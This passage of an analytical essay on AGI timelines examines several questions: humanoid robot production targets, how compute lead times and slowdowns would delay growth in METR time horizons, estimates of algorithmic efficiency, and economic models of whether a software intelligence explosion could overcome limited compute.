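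Forethought thinks the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong argued that a self-copying factory powered by solar panels would be slower. This is true if each new factory has to make its own panels. If a panel took six months to generate the energy used to make it, a solar-powered industry could not double faster than that, however quickly its robots worked.

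### Targets and results

In January 2025, Musk said Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek. Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped 150 to 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

Tesla started producing its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, in October 2026. Musk wants to make 20,000 of these humanoid robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). The whole world shipped only slightly more than that in the first half of 2026. If Optimus needed as many planetary reducers as the simple humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation, a year of production at that rate would take twice the world's current annual output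 of them, though Tesla makes many parts itself. Tesla also plans a line in Texas for 10 million robots a year but has not disclosed how many it makes now, according to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides*.

Tesla cleared the old car lines at Fremont in 46 days, which supports the short conversion times in Denain and Rivière's study. But *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that the company still has about 10,000 parts and production details to sort out, including the hands, and that China restricts the supply of rare-earth magnets for the robots' motors. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the first robots will collect training data.

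The Chinese company AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Market analysts expect far fewer humanoids than Musk does. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of about 510,000 in 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for 2026 already looks too high, since manufacturers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter to reach it. Neither 2030 forecast assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work.

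### From the first capable robot to most physical work

Billions of people do physical work. Suppose 2 billion of them work 40 hours a week, and a robot works 20 hours a day, seven days a week. At human speed, one robot does the work of 3.5 people, so replacing all 2 billion workers would take about 570 million robots. At a third of human speed, the fast end of Epoch AI's range for today's robots, it would take about 1.7 billion.

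Robots also wear out. If they last three years, as Todd assumes, building 10 million a year would sustain a fleet of only 30 million. Even if those robots worked as fast as people, they would do about 5 per cent of the work. Maintaining a fleet of 570 million would take 190 million new robots a year.

Denain and Rivière's precedents suggest that output of an established product could double every 10 to 16 months after a jump in demand. If humanoid production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then grew at that pace, it would pass 190 million a year between mid-2034 and late 2036, roughly seven to nine years after robots became capable. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects large-scale production to take longer, with 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots, partly because regulators have to approve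 them.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the contest definition of AGI as requiring robots at work on a large scale, so most of the time needed to build robots in large numbers would count as delay. None of it would count under a definition that a single robot can satisfy.

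## How many years would slower growth in computing power add?

Shortages of chips, electricity or money are more likely to slow the growth of computing power than to stop it. The number of years this would add depends on how much that growth slows and how much AI progress relies on it, and forecasters have to estimate both.

### Why bigger projects take longer

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects have longer lead times. A company that needs a few hundred chips for a month can rent them within days, but one that needs tens of millions has to wait while others build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories.

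| What has to happen | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

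Some of these figures combine several waits. Machines for a factory upgrade take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing them and reaching full output takes up the rest of the two years. Between 2010 and 2020, American chip factories took about two and a half years to build, but permits can add years. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years, and Edelman and Ho used the low end because AI companies can pay to remove some obstacles.

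From the first row of the table to the last, investment grows about 10,000-fold, or four tenfold steps, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Edelman and Ho therefore estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

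Five years may seem too long, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps. The delays add up because investors want to see what each expansion earns before they pay for the next. In a simplified version of the calculation, OpenAI grows in 2.2-fold steps that used to take a year each. Each step now lengthens the lead time by log₁₀(2.2), or 0.34 years, so five steps take

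1.34 + 1.68 + 2.03 + 2.37 + 2.71 ≈ 10.1 years instead of 5.

If OpenAI ordered each expansion without waiting for the results of the previous one, the waits would overlap and the delay would be less than two years.

Edelman and Ho have doubts of their own. Investors might learn to predict what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did in Memphis. A government could also pay for a crash programme. Edelman and Ho are also unsure about the rule itself, and say that a tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, although their main calculation uses a year. In the simplified version, eight months per tenfold increase gives a delay of 3.4 years, and four months gives 1.7.

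The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both well above 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, even though the largest developers are planning projects that cost far more than their current profits. This is hard to reconcile with investors waiting for results at every stage.

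Evidence from individual sites is mixed. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but newer construction plans point to January 2028. The Abilene site had only a quarter of its planned 2026 power running by April. Companies do face long lead times, but several of these waits now overlap, so five years is probably too high an estimate of the delay. New chip factories have the longest lead time, and AI companies have only begun to need them.

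### What a time horizon measures

If a data centre is finished late, AI is not delayed by the same number of years. To estimate the effect, researchers need a measure of AI progress that they can compare with compute. The most widely used is METR's time horizon.

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find each model's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

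From 2019 to 2025, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months, but it has grown faster more recently. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a figure between these two, about four months.

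The time horizon has become hard to measure. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented an update for METR with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

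The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the recent rate. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they are.

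### How compute growth could determine horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive that if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Growth rate here means doublings per year, so it halves when growth slows from fourfold a year (two doublings) to twofold (one doubling).

They begin by assuming that a model's horizon depends only on its effective training compute, which is its training compute C multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, A. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent, then

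horizon growth = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Their next assumption is the most contestable. They treat experimental compute, E, as the only input to better algorithms, as if there were always enough researchers to use it:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If experimental compute, E, grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Research would speed up if A grew more slowly than this, because experiments would outpace the rising difficulty, and would slow down if A grew faster.

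Finally, they assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, so C and E grow at the same rate. Substituting gives

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

Horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. Forecasting with the formula requires assuming that γ will stay constant and ignoring the time it takes to turn new chips into better algorithms and finished models.

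Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, doubling the training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon by 37 per cent. Doubling all R&D compute eventually lengthens it by about 85 per cent, because the extra experiments also improve the algorithms.

If human researchers also contribute to progress and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. This estimate still leaves out research done by AI, which could grow much faster than the staff.

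The assumption of constant shares could matter more for a few years. Edelman and Ho expected developers to keep expanding their training runs for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. Suppose training takes a tenth of R&D compute and keeps growing fourfold a year while the total doubles. Training's share would rise to 20 per cent after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three. The compute left for experiments would grow for the first two years but shrink in the third, so a company could only delay the slowdown this way.

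### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant and the algorithms stay the same, a graph of horizon against training compute should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of very different sizes, all trained in nearly the same way.

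The researchers measured horizons for Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. For Qwen, they estimated horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They then fitted lines to all 30 data points, using the same slope throughout but a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Training compute explained 90.6 per cent of the variation in horizons that remained after accounting for those levels.

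The largest models did somewhat worse than the lines predicted, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the larger ones with too little for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the share explained rose to 94.9 per cent. A slightly curved line explained still more, 97.2 per cent, which may mean that extra compute helps less and less.

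Compute varied about 10,000-fold, but two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. The test also covers only part of the theory. It shows that more training compute lengthens horizons when algorithms stay the same, but not that experimental compute is what improves algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues infer from their data that A grows about 3.5-fold a year. This agrees with an earlier estimate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

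### The forecast delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Their projection has OpenAI's compute growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and much more slowly afterwards.

They found that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80 per cent reliability would come seven years later than the trend suggests, but a one-week horizon at 50 per cent would come only two years later. If extra compute helps less and less, as the curved line implies, the one-week horizon would also come seven years late.

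The delay is longer for harder milestones because AI reaches them later, after more of the slow growth. As a rule,

delay = (doublings still needed when growth slows) × (extra time per doubling).

Suppose horizons have reached 16 hours and are doubling every four months when compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. The doubling time becomes eight months. Reaching one month of full-time work, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. These would take 13.5 months at the old rate and 27 months at the new one.

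Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. If the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth as long, or 3.2 hours, it must double 5.7 times to reach a month, and the slowdown adds 23 months instead of 13.5.

By a rough reconstruction, the forecast implies a severe slowdown. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2.3 hours in August 2025. If horizons doubled every seven months, they would reach about 40 hours at the start of 2028 and 167 hours in March 2029. For them to reach 167 hours only in 2033, as forecast, each of the last two doublings must take about two and a half years. Compute growth must therefore fall to about a quarter of its former rate, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. Since each dollar buys more compute every year, OpenAI's spending would hardly grow.

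### What has changed since the forecast

Horizons have grown faster than the forecast assumed. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate. With a four-month doubling time, horizons grow eightfold a year. Compute would have had to grow about as fast to stay in proportion, but OpenAI's computing power only quadrupled.

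Something other than compute growth must have contributed. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. This may have improved performance on METR's tasks more than on most work. AI has also begun to speed up research, as METR found at Anthropic, though METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

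If reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost, horizons may return to the older trend, and the original delay estimates would be about right. If the faster trend lasts, slower compute growth causes shorter delays, because halving that growth adds four months to each doubling instead of seven, and AI passes more milestones before the slowdown begins.

OpenAI's spending plans have grown too. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. The Information's article from the same month, which the forecast used, gave $350 billion in its headline. Sam Altman later spoke of commitments worth $1.4 trillion for 30 GW of computing, but by February 2026 the target was about $600 billion through 2030, according to CGTN (2026). In July, it reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026), and a company presentation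 from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan, 2026).

The last figure is about 2.4 times the one in The Information's headline. If OpenAI's R&D compute in 2030 were also 2.4 times what the forecast assumed, horizons would be roughly 2.4 times as long. With horizons doubling every two and a half years, the one-month horizon would arrive about three years earlier, in 2030 instead of 2033, even without the faster recent trend.

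The larger plan still implies slower growth. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, its annual spending has to grow about 1.65-fold a year to total $856 billion by the end of 2030. Recently it has grown threefold a year. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before, compute growth falls from 4.2-fold to 2.3-fold a year, similar to the fall from fourfold to twofold in the example.

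OpenAI may also be unable to carry out the plan. The company is on track to use up the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Its forecast depends on revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The research firm Bernstein counted only the contracts OpenAI had disclosed and estimated that its spending on computing infrastructure could reach $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Construction delays or cancelled projects would lower that figure.

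These totals also cover all compute, whereas the model depends on compute for R&D. CGTN reports that OpenAI's costs for running its models quadrupled in 2025. If total compute quadruples while the share used for R&D falls from a half to a quarter, R&D compute only doubles.

The table applies the recent trend to three milestones. It starts from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 that doubles every four months. In the three slowdown scenarios, the growth rate of compute halves immediately, halves at the start of 2028, or falls to a quarter at the start of 2028.

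| 50% horizon | Date without a slowdown | Delay if growth halves now | Delay if growth halves in 2028 | Delay if growth falls to a quarter in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | 14 months | None | None |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | 28 months | 7 months | 21 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | Late 2029 | 41 months | 20 months | 5 years |

The four-year delay to the one-month horizon disappears if the recent trend continues until 2028, because AI reaches that horizon before growth in computing power slows. But a severe slowdown would still delay the hardest milestone by years. These dates come from extrapolating a short trend very far, so the differences between the columns are more useful than the dates.

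### Why a long time horizon is not AGI

A model with a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability would fail half of the month-long tasks on which METR tested it. Few employers would accept that failure rate from a person, but a company could run several copies of the model on the same task if it could easily recognise a good result.

Much work has no such check. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them than on coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Writing excellent code does not bring a researcher much closer to running a laboratory if they cannot tell which projects are worth doing.

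The horizon also leaves out much of what people do at work. An experienced employee knows which customer to call and which rules nobody follows, and the job may never divide into separate tasks with a clear end. The horizon excludes physical work entirely. No one knows what horizon would correspond to AGI, even for desk work, so the model cannot give a date for AGI.

Progress on real work may also be slower than on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI's researchers use AI. It finds that the horizon at 80 per cent success on their work was far shorter than the METR trend suggests and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Four months at one company is a short record, and people may give AI different kinds of work as it improves. But Naam's data come from actual research, which is closer to what AGI would have to do than tasks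 chosen because a computer can score them.

If he is right, a compute slowdown would add more time than the table implies. Suppose horizons on real work double every eight months instead of every four. Halving compute growth would then add eight months to each doubling, and AI would have more doublings left when the slowdown began.

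## Could better software make up for scarce hardware?

A developer that can't get more chips can try to do more with the ones it has. A training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute helps as much as tripling the number of chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. The name is slightly misleading, because much of the improvement comes from better training data.

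### How fast software improves

The most widely cited estimate of the gain from better software is threefold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors published it in 2024, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A 2025 paper by Ho and others, which Genewein and colleagues cite, puts the gain at about sixfold. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, found a much higher rate for models from 2023 to 2025. Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and his best guess is now tenfold.

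| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training |
| Ho and co-authors, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | Catching up with earlier models |

Some of the disagreement is about which stages of training to count. Much of recent models' skill comes from post-training, which includes learning to reason through a problem before answering. Developers publish little about how much compute this takes, so the older estimates mostly leave it out.

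MIRI also measured a different quantity, which was how quickly the least training compute needed to reach each level of performance had fallen. Later developers can reach a given level with less compute by training a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A developer trying to build the first AGI would have no better model to copy, so MIRI's figures are a poor guide to how much sooner software could bring AGI.

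The method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is also very sensitive to the data. The estimated yearly gain was about twofold for one level of performance and 30,000-fold for another. The median across levels was 16-fold, and the 60-fold figure is an average with weights chosen by judgement. A reader suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute were driving the result. Without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

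### How much of the gain depended on growing compute

These estimates treat software progress as separate from hardware, even though some inventions improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a run of 10^15 FLOP, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. In a run 30 times larger, at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient.

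The total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer is over 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP. Most of it comes from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla balance between model size and the amount of training text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that earlier studies could have counted one algorithm's growing advantage at larger scales as a steady supply of new algorithms. Much of the measured progress would not have happened if compute had stopped growing.

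The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers another factor of 100,000. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Ho notes that AI has recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for different algorithms.

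The more software progress depends on growing compute, the harder it is for better software to make up for a hardware shortage. Suppose hardware growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, and software had been improving threefold a year. Together they had raised effective compute twelvefold a year before the slowdown. The table shows what happens if none, half or all of the software gain depends on growth in compute, and how much faster research would have to go to restore twelvefold growth.

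| Share of software gain that depends on compute growth | New software gain per year | New growth in effective compute | Research speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0-fold | 6.0-fold | 1.6 times |
| Half | 2.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 2.2 times |
| All | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.3 times |

The last row gives the same result as the compute-slowdown model, in which halving compute growth halves the growth of everything else. The speed-ups in the final column are small enough that AI help with research might provide them.

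### The software intelligence explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which improve the software again. Each cycle could be faster than the last, even without any new chips. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion.

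Whether the cycle speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
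|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Many are based on software improving threefold a year, and using a tenfold rate instead would roughly double them. But they also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research, which makes them too high. Ho thinks these corrections make an explosion less likely overall, though he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at about 15 per cent.

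Davidson and Houlden are more confident. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of recent progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

An explosion also needs room for improvement. Forethought estimates that software could eventually become about a trillion times as efficient. It assumes that a future model takes 10^29 FLOP to train, 100,000 times as much as a human lifetime of learning. It then multiplies that gap by between 10,000 and 10 billion to account for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. The calculation is too rough to give a reliable limit, but it suggests that software has more room to improve than chips do.

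A shortage of compute could delay AGI even if AI research software could eventually improve itself extremely fast, because AI first has to become good enough to do that research.

### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. Economists often describe how far one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights, it is

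research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here compute means experimental compute, and labour includes AI researchers. Both are measured relative to their present levels, so research effort starts at 1. The exponent ρ determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − ρ). If ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour, which is close to the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic.

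Now suppose compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

Research can go at most twice as fast as it does now if the exponent is −1, and at most 2^5, or 32, times as fast if it is −0.2.

| Exponent (ρ) | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
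|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The exponent makes little difference when labour increases moderately. Ten times the labour roughly doubles or triples the speed of research in every row, which would make up for much of a hardware slowdown. The exponent matters far more when there are thousands of AI researchers for every human researcher.

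In 2025, Tom Davidson used this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that limited compute need not stop an explosion. With an exponent of −0.2, software progress could become about 30 times as fast as it is now, fitting ten years of progress into four months.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises the opposing argument of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs and less by automating AI research. They point out that R&D has accounted for only about 20 per cent of past growth in labour productivity. An Epoch AI post quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* cites an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concludes that even at this elasticity,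 limited compute would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that this elasticity would limit the speed of progress to about six times today's, but he could not tell where the tenfold limit came from.

Factories are weak evidence about research, because a better assembly-line worker still needs the machine, while a better researcher can choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early. But small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

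The equal weights are also an assumption. They imply that 1 per cent more labour and 1 per cent more compute would help research equally today. With an exponent of −0.4, the limit on speed is 5.7 times with equal weights, 32 times if compute has a weight of one quarter, and about 2 times if it has a weight of three quarters. A reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if labour and compute were in balance now, because over 13 years the compute available for experiments grew about 100 million-fold and the number of researchers only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Davidson replied that this criticism is weaker if research depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models, because those have become much more expensive.

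### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can easily replace labour.

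In the baseline version, the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. If the elasticity is above 1, research speed has no ceiling, so an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough.

Their second version counts experiments at the scale of the leading models instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because models grew faster than compute prices fell. But companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the theory allows. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

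Both results may be unreliable. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu lacked data, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest that experiments used far more compute than final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but the estimates could be badly wrong if it changed. A later correction for better algorithms, which let companies do more research with the same compute, lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89. That is too close to 1 to tell from the data whether there is a ceiling.

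The second version has one point in its favour. Accounting for the size of the leading models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Tamay Besiroglu, another researcher who has worked at Epoch AI, points out in the discussion of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software and hardware have improved at very similar rates, both before and after the rise of deep learning. This would be expected if software progress depends on hardware, although more money and more researchers could also have driven both.

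### Is AI research speeding itself up yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", in which it keeps getting faster with no increase in human researchers or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software progress) > 1.

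They put the returns to research at 1, because software and the effort spent on it have both grown about threefold a year. A 2.7-fold software improvement adds about 6.5 ECI points. Each point must therefore increase research effort by about 1 / 6.5, or 15 per cent.

The current figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of

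4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9 per cent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. It also measures how much faster people do their own tasks, which are only part of research. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho now believes, and research effort still grows threefold, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If AI only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, below either threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than before, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models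 had grown 100-fold in six months.

The other evidence from AI companies points in the same direction, but none of it measures the strength of the feedback.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code is not the same as more progress |
| Research decisions, Claude against Anthropic's researchers | Claude's was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic judged its own model |
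| Working days with very-high-effort contributions to OpenAI's Codex | About 8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier | One software project |
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | People estimated their own gains |

The Codex figures come from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and Cunningham and colleagues report the others. They also note that AI beats people at some optimisation problems, even when the people spend 8 to 40 hours on them, but usually fails at complex debugging. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is more relevant to this question, but Anthropic was still able to buy more compute.

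AI may help with only some parts of research, in which case progress would speed up briefly and then slow. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one, making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by only 50%. Some parts also have little room to improve. If chips already run at half their possible speed, better programming can at most double it.

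Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results might also hold back millions of AI researchers. Newer theory has not settled whether better software could make up for scarce compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can replace human thinking in research, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

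### How much spare hardware would there be?

Better software cannot bring AGI into use if there is too little hardware to run it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this limit separately from the feedback in AI research. The strength of the feedback is

R = (boost to research from better AI) × (share of the boost that reaches the next AI system) / (rate at which progress gets harder).

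Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and to a smaller one if R is below 1, though even then AGI can arrive earlier than it would without feedback. In Burtsev's example, AGI takes 24 years from 2026 with no feedback, about 21 years with weak feedback that never pushes R above 1, and about 13 years with somewhat stronger feedback that briefly pushes R above 1.

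Burtsev then adds hardware to the 13-year case. He defines headroom as the effective compute that the world's infrastructure can support when software is ready for AGI, divided by the compute that AGI needs. He tries three values.

| Headroom | When hardware becomes the limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Never | No delay |
| 2 | After AGI, but before superintelligence | Only superintelligence comes later |
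| 0.75 | Before AGI | Both come later |

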